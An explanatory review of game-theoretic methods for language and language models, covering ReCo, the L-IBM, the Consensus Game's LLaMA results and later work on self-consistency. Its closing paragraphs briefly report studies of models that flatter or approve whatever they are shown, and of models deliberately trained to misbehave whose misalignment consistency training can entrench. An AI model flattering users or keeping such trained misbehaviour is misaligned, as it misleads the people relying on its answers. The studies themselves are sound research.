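Conventions matter in language too, where the actions are words. In *Regularized Conventions*, Jacob, Farina and Andreas (2023) applied piKL-hedge to a signaling game between a speaker and a listener. In their model, ReCo, the speaker and listener each score 1 if the listener guesses the speaker's meaning, and a longer utterance may lower the speaker's score. Each also loses points for departing from the default use of the words, which serves as the anchor.

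Someone who hears that some of the guests have left will usually infer that not all of them have, although the sentence would be true either way. To see how ReCo produces this inference, suppose that by default a speaker who means "all" is equally likely to say "some" or "all", and a listener who hears "some" is equally likely to think of "some but not all" or "all". The word "all" always gets the meaning across, while "some" does so half the time. At λ = 0.5, the speaker will therefore say "all" 73% of the time. A listener who expects this will take "some" to exclude "all" 81% of the time, which gives the speaker another reason to avoid "some". The process settles when both figures reach 84%. At λ = 1 it settles at 66%, and at λ = 0.2 at 99%. (These calculations count a correct guess as worth 1 for each meaning, without averaging over the meanings.)

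ReCo can also take into account how much effort a phrase takes and how common an event is. "I got the door to open" suggests trouble with the door, whereas "I opened the door" does not. Either phrase could describe either event, but using the shorter one for the more common event saves effort. ReCo reaches this interpretation without changes, while Jacob and colleagues say RSA needs substantial modification.

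ReCo is closely related to RSA, but it specifies what the speaker and listener are trying to achieve rather than the steps by which they reason. When all meanings are equally common and no words are penalized, ReCo's calculations resemble RSA's, except that ReCo averages over earlier rounds and applies the default meanings in every round instead of only at the start.

Jacob and colleagues compared the models with people's judgments in four small reference games collected by the psychologist Michael Frank. ReCo's predictions had a 95.96% correlation with the judgments, against 95.07% for RSA and 73.57% for a literal listener. ReCo and RSA tied on three of the games and differed only on the fourth, where ReCo reached 98.18% and RSA 94.74%. The figures use the best settings for each model, so all of them may be higher than they would be on new data.

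ReCo identified the target 83.62% of the time on the color descriptions that the L-IBM also models, and RSA did so 83.41% of the time. If the test set had about 4,700 rounds, as it did for the L-IBM, the difference is about ten rounds. A literal listener scored 83.34%, so this task offers little evidence for any account of how people reason beyond literal meaning.

### Too little search or too much habit?

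ReCo and the L-IBM explain the same descriptions differently. Suppose a speaker calls a bluish purple "purple" although a purer purple is next to it. In the L-IBM, the speaker has not considered what the listener will choose, while in ReCo the speaker may have considered it but is reluctant to stretch the word "blue". Accuracy gives little reason to prefer either explanation, because ReCo's score falls between the L-IBM's score with players grouped by skill and its score with rounds grouped by difficulty.

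The two explanations should predict different mistakes in other situations. A chess player who searches too briefly may miss a winning sequence even if it begins with a familiar move, while a player who relies on habit may overlook an unusual move that wins immediately. Extra time should help the first player more than the second.

The L-IBM's chess experiment, which compared varying the number of search steps with varying c, seems to offer a direct test. But the number of steps also changes the pull of the prior. In Grill and colleagues' analysis, the strength of the penalty after N steps is

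λ_N = c · √N / (|A| + N)

where |A| is the number of legal moves. With 30 legal moves and c = 2, it falls from 0.18 after 50 steps to 0.07 after 800. Keeping the search at 50 steps and lowering c to 0.77 would weaken the penalty by the same amount.

Jacob and Andreas's papers give different versions of this formula. In the main text of the piKL paper, the strength grows with √N, while in an appendix, which follows Grill and colleagues, it shrinks as N grows. The shrinking version is correct when the search compares average values, as it does here. In the L-IBM paper, Jacob and colleagues divide by the number of visits to each move instead of the total. In every version, c and the number of steps are part of the same factor, which multiplies the prior's influence.

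The finding that strong players search for longer is therefore partly a finding that they rely less on habit. When Jacob and colleagues varied c instead, they inferred lower values for stronger players and longer games, which also suggests less reliance on habit. The two parameters are not interchangeable, because more steps also improve the estimates of each move's value, and c also affects which moves the search explores. But the L-IBM's small lead in that experiment can't show which explanation is better. A cleaner experiment, which neither paper reports, would vary the search length while holding the final penalty fixed, and then vary the penalty while holding the search fixed.

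## Does making a language model agree with itself make it more accurate?

One way to use a language model to choose between possible answers is to ask it the question and see which answer it is most likely to produce. Another is to show it each answer and ask whether that answer is correct. The two methods should lead to the same choice, but in *The Consensus Game*, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that they gave different answers to 38% to 69% of questions, depending on the test and the model. Two methods that picked at random from four options would differ 75% of the time.

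A model generating an answer may spread its probability over several contradictory options, and its judgment of a given answer may depend on how the question is worded. Jacob and colleagues wanted generating and judging to agree on the correct answer while staying as close as possible to the model's original probabilities. They treated the two methods as players in a signaling game, a generator and a discriminator, and used piKL to look for an equilibrium.

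### How the Consensus Game works

The game needs a question and a fixed list of candidate answers, which may be the options in a multiple-choice test or answers sampled from the model. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, for example, the candidates might include Honolulu, Chicago and Nairobi. Each round has four steps:

1. A fair coin toss determines whether the generator should give a correct or an incorrect answer.
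2. The generator sees the result and chooses a candidate.
3. The discriminator sees the candidate but not the coin, and guesses whether the generator was supposed to be correct or incorrect.
4. If the guess is right, both players score 1. If not, both score 0.

The expected score for both players is

u = ½ Σ_v Σ_y π_G(y | v) · π_D(v | y)

where v is the result of the toss ("correct" or "incorrect"), y is the candidate, and π_G and π_D are the policies of the generator and the discriminator. The score doesn't depend on where Obama was born. If the generator chooses Nairobi when it should be correct and Honolulu when it should be incorrect, and the discriminator interprets these choices accordingly, both players score 1 every time. To discourage such codes, Jacob and colleagues add piKL's penalty for leaving the anchor, which for each player is an initial policy taken from the language model.

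The researchers adjust the model's raw probabilities to get the initial policies, because a common phrase may be a likely output whether or not it answers the question. They also ask the model for an incorrect answer by changing "Answer:" to "Incorrect Answer:" in the prompt. They then divide each candidate's probability under one prompt by the sum of its probabilities under both, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

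Suppose the model gives Chicago a probability of 60% and Honolulu 40% when asked for a correct answer, and 90% and 10% when asked for an incorrect one. Dividing each city's first probability by the sum of its two probabilities gives 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 for Chicago and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for Honolulu. After rescaling to add up to 100%, Honolulu has 67% and Chicago 33%.

The discriminator's probabilities go through a similar process, which compares each candidate with the others. If the model gives Honolulu a 90% probability of being correct and Chicago 80%, the normalized figures are 61% and 41%. Normalizing can therefore separate the candidates even when the model rates almost all of them as likely to be correct.

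The players then update their policies with the piKL-hedge formula. For the generator, the value of a candidate after t rounds is

Q_G(y | v) = (1/2t) Σ π_D(v | y)

where the sum runs over the discriminator's policies in all the rounds so far. The generator thus moves toward candidates that the discriminator has been interpreting correctly, and the discriminator adapts to the generator in the same way. The program works directly with these probabilities, so it doesn't need to toss a coin. After 5,000 rounds, equilibrium-ranking orders the candidates by the final policy of either player. The language model itself does not change, and at about 40 microseconds per round the whole game takes 0.2 seconds.

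### Agreeing on the wrong answer

The generator and discriminator can still agree on a wrong answer despite the penalty. Consider an invented example with two candidate answers, one right and one wrong, and figures calculated from the paper's formulas rather than taken from its experiments. The generator starts by giving the right answer 40% of the time when asked to be correct and 60% of the time when asked to be incorrect. The discriminator starts with an 80% probability of calling the right answer correct and a 20% probability of calling the wrong one correct.

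At λ = 0.1, the value Jacob and colleagues use, there is an equilibrium in which the generator gives the right answer 99% of the time when asked to be correct, and the discriminator calls that answer correct 99.8% of the time. In another, these figures are 0.6% and 2.8%, so the players agree on the wrong answer. At λ = 1, the penalty is so strong that the players never come to agree, and the only equilibrium has figures of 47% and 80%.

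With the weaker penalty, the result depends on where the players start and how they update. Here they reach the right answer because the discriminator starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of it, while the generator starts with odds of only 1.5 to 1 against it. In symmetric cases like this one, with the same settings for both players, if the players agree, they agree on the answer that the more confident player initially preferred. If the discriminator had been equally confident in the wrong answer, both players would have ended up there.

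Multiplying the players' initial probabilities would produce the same choice without a game. The right answer gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the wrong one gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

### Results on LLaMA

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on two of Meta's 2023 LLaMA models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, both far weaker than current models. The multiple-choice tests covered academic subjects (MMLU), school science (ARC), reading comprehension (RACE), and helpful, honest and harmless behavior (HHH). The table shows the percentage of questions each method answered correctly. "Ordinary ranking" uses the raw probabilities of the answers, and the next three columns use the normalized policies before any play. The last column uses the discriminator's final policy. The generator's final policy scored within 0.7 points of it on every test.

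| Test and model | Ordinary ranking | Generator before play | Discriminator before play | Product of the two | After the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 7B | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 35.8 | 39.9 |
| MMLU, 13B | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| ARC-Easy, 7B | 68.2 | 69.5 | 52.5 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| ARC-Easy, 13B | 71.2 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| ARC-Challenge, 7B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.5 | 58.3 |
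| ARC-Challenge, 13B | 51.9 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| RACE-Middle, 7B | 57.7 | 60.4 | 51.5 | 62.8 | 63.5 |
| RACE-Middle, 13B | 60.1 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 67.5 | 68.6 |
| RACE-High, 7B | 46.4 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 55.9 | 56.4 |
| RACE-High, 13B | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| HHH, 7B | 59.3 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| HHH, 13B | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| Average | 53.5 | 57.8 | 53.4 | 60.4 | 61.4 |

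The full method improves on ordinary ranking by an average of 7.9 points, but just multiplying the normalized policies gains 6.9. On ARC-Challenge with the 7B model, normalizing the generator raises accuracy from 47.3% to 56.5%. The game raises it to 58.3%, and the product reaches 58.5%. Normalization is essential to the product, because multiplying the raw probabilities gives an average of only 53.7%. Jacob and colleagues write that the product consistently does worse than the game, but it does at least as well in three of the twelve rows.

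The best evidence for the game itself comes from MMLU with the 13B model. The game scored 45.1% and the product scored 43.1%, while no other method in the paper's main comparison scored above 41.9%. MMLU has thousands of questions, so the game's two-point lead over the product is unlikely to be luck.

The paper also compares these small models with much larger ones. On ARC-Challenge, the 7B model scored 58.3% after the game, compared with 56.0% for LLaMA-65B and 53.0% for Google's PaLM-540B. But the larger models used ordinary ranking, and normalization alone had already raised the 7B model's score above both of theirs. A fairer comparison is with LLaMA-65B using contrastive decoding, another method that corrects a model's probabilities. It scored 59.7% on ARC-Challenge, below the 13B model's 61.4% after the game, and 76.9% on ARC-Easy, just above the 13B model's 76.4%.

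The game scored 61.1% on HHH with the 13B model, well below the 69.2% that the discriminator scored alone. With different penalties (0.01 for the generator and 1 for the discriminator), it reached 70.6%. These penalties keep the discriminator near its initial policy and let the generator move toward it, which helps only if one knows in advance that the discriminator is more accurate. HHH has 200 questions, so each score has a standard error of over three percentage points.

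The game also added little when the candidates were free-form answers sampled from the model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, the 13B model's generator scored 39.83% with its final policy (standard deviation 2.20 over five runs), and the discriminator scored 39.05% before play (1.42). On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the better of the two final policies scored 23.0% with the 13B model, against 22.5% for a majority vote among 20 sampled solutions. With the 7B model, the figures were 15.1% and 14.7%. According to MIT News' *Using ideas from game theory to improve the reliability of language models*, the system struggled with math because it couldn't generate wrong answers, which the method needs for comparison.

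### Why asking for a wrong answer helps

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, provide a theoretical reason for a correction very close to the generator's normalization. They consider an ideal agent that is uncertain which answers are correct but always acts on its beliefs. When asked for a correct answer it never gives one it believes to be wrong, and when asked for an incorrect answer it never gives one it believes to be right. They prove that

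p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_G′) · r

Here p_V is the probability that the agent judges an answer correct, p_G is the probability that it gives that answer when asked for a correct one, and p_G′ is the probability that it gives it when asked for an incorrect one. The factor r allows for a phrase being more common in one situation than in the other. If r is close to 1, ranking answers by p_G / p_G′ gives the same order as ranking them by p_V. The Consensus Game's normalization divides p_G by p_G + p_G′, which also gives that order.

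"Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" may be equally correct, for example, but a model is more likely to produce the first because it is more common. Dividing by p_G′ removes much of this advantage. The correction is an approximation, because language models do not have consistent beliefs like the ideal agent's and nobody can measure r directly. Even so, when Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model scored examples of categories such as "fruit", the correction raised how often the model ranked a correct example above an incorrect one from 66.9% to 81.2%.

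### Did the answers become more consistent?

Quanta Magazine's *Game Theory Can Make AI More Correct and Efficient* reported that the game improved both a model's accuracy and its internal consistency. The published paper reports how often the two methods disagree before the game, but gives no figure for afterward. The players' nearly identical final scores suggest that they usually agree, as expected in a game that rewards agreement. But that agreement is only between the policies computed for a particular question and list of candidates. Asking the language model the same question in the two ordinary ways would still produce the same conflicting answers.

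The paper reports that the game's percentage improvement over ordinary ranking tended to be larger where the initial disagreement was greater, with a correlation of 0.64. This does not show that agreement caused the improvement, because most of it came from normalization.

Researchers outside the project praised it. Shayegan Omidshafiei of the robotics company Field AI told Quanta that the paper was one of the first to address self-consistency systematically, and he liked that the method required no training. Ahmad Beirami of Google Research told MIT News that the reported gains were promising and might lead to a "paradigm shift" in how models generate text.

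### Other games

In *Truth or Deceit?*, Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2024) object that the Consensus Game has many equilibria, is not guaranteed to converge, and can take a long time to settle. They propose the Bayesian Decoding Game, which rewards players for ranking all the candidates in the same order. Each player responds to the other's latest policy instead of an average of past ones. In one example, players agreed within 100 rounds in this game, compared with 3,000 in the Consensus Game.

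Jacob and colleagues had already pointed out the problem of multiple equilibria, which is why they added the penalty. The Bayesian game has the same problem, since Zhang, Zang and Kainz prove that its basic form has 24 equilibria when there are four candidates. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof of convergence, but they expect it in games with a shared payoff like theirs and observed it in practice. Running 5,000 rounds takes a fraction of a second, so speed matters little.

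On eight multiple-choice comparisons, the Bayesian game averaged 60.1% and the Consensus Game 59.0%. The Bayesian game scored higher on seven of them. With the 13B model, it scored lower on RACE-High (60.3% versus 62.8%) and slightly lower on GSM8K (22.7% versus 23.0%), which was not one of the eight. Even a proof that the players will agree would not guarantee that their answer is correct.

Later researchers have used games for other parts of text generation. *Decoding Game* (Chen, Hagrass and Klusowski, 2024) describes a game between a player who chooses words and an opponent who alters the true probabilities of the language to make those choices look bad. The paper shows that common methods of discarding unlikely words approximate the best strategy against this opponent.

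Jafari, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2026) propose Nash decoding in *Nash Equilibrium Text*. Each position in a sentence is a player that chooses the most probable word given all the others. The text is in equilibrium when no word can be replaced with a more probable one while the others stay fixed. In one example, the method changes "Barcelona" to "Madrid" in a sentence about the capital of Spain. It has no discriminator, and Jafari and colleagues note that more probable text is not necessarily more correct. On three question-answering tests, its answers matched the reference answers better than those of ordinary models up to 18 times larger, though every model was told how long its answer should be.

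Jacob was working on an "ensemble game" in 2024. According to Quanta, a large model would score a point for giving the same answer as a smaller ally and another for giving a different answer from a smaller adversary. Quanta described early results as encouraging but gave no figures. The abstract of Jacob's 2024 doctoral thesis does not mention the game.

### Agreement and accuracy in newer models

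Much stronger models still disagree with their own judgments. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which have since been replaced by newer versions. Each model tried to produce something that met a condition, such as an example of a concept, and then judged whether it had succeeded. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.89 when the task was to give a valid example and 0.60 when it was to list true examples.

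The more consistent models repeated more of the medical mistakes in a doctor-verified set, even after Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed for differences in medical knowledge. The pattern held between models but not between topics within a model, and it depended heavily on one test, in which a model gives an incomplete explanation and then judges it. A model may appear consistent on this test only because it approves of whatever it sees. Ten models are too few to show that consistency causes mistakes, but the results show that consistency is a poor substitute for checking answers.

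Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, studied a different kind of consistency, whether GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same answer when a financial question was changed, for instance by rewording it or reordering the options. Consistent answers were more often right, and keeping only those would have reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. But 60% of wrong answers were highly consistent, and in most of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time. A method that relies on agreement alone can't detect these errors.

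Training a model to agree with itself can work when its judgments are better than its answers. Rodriguez and colleagues chose tasks where this was true and trained models to rank answers to match their own judgments, also using some correct labels. On a programming test, this raised how often Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, ranked correct programs above incorrect ones from 72.9% to 94.2%, compared with 84.5% when it was trained on the labels alone. For a smaller model, Qwen 3.5, training on the labels alone worked better (94.1% compared with 88.9%). They did not test whether the models' first-choice answers improved.

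Andreas still supports the broader idea and co-wrote *Position: It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues that developers miss failures such as flattery and faulty logic because they evaluate each answer separately, and that they should look at how a model's answers to different questions fit together. But training for consistency can also preserve bad behavior. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency-training methods to 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave and found that the effects varied significantly.
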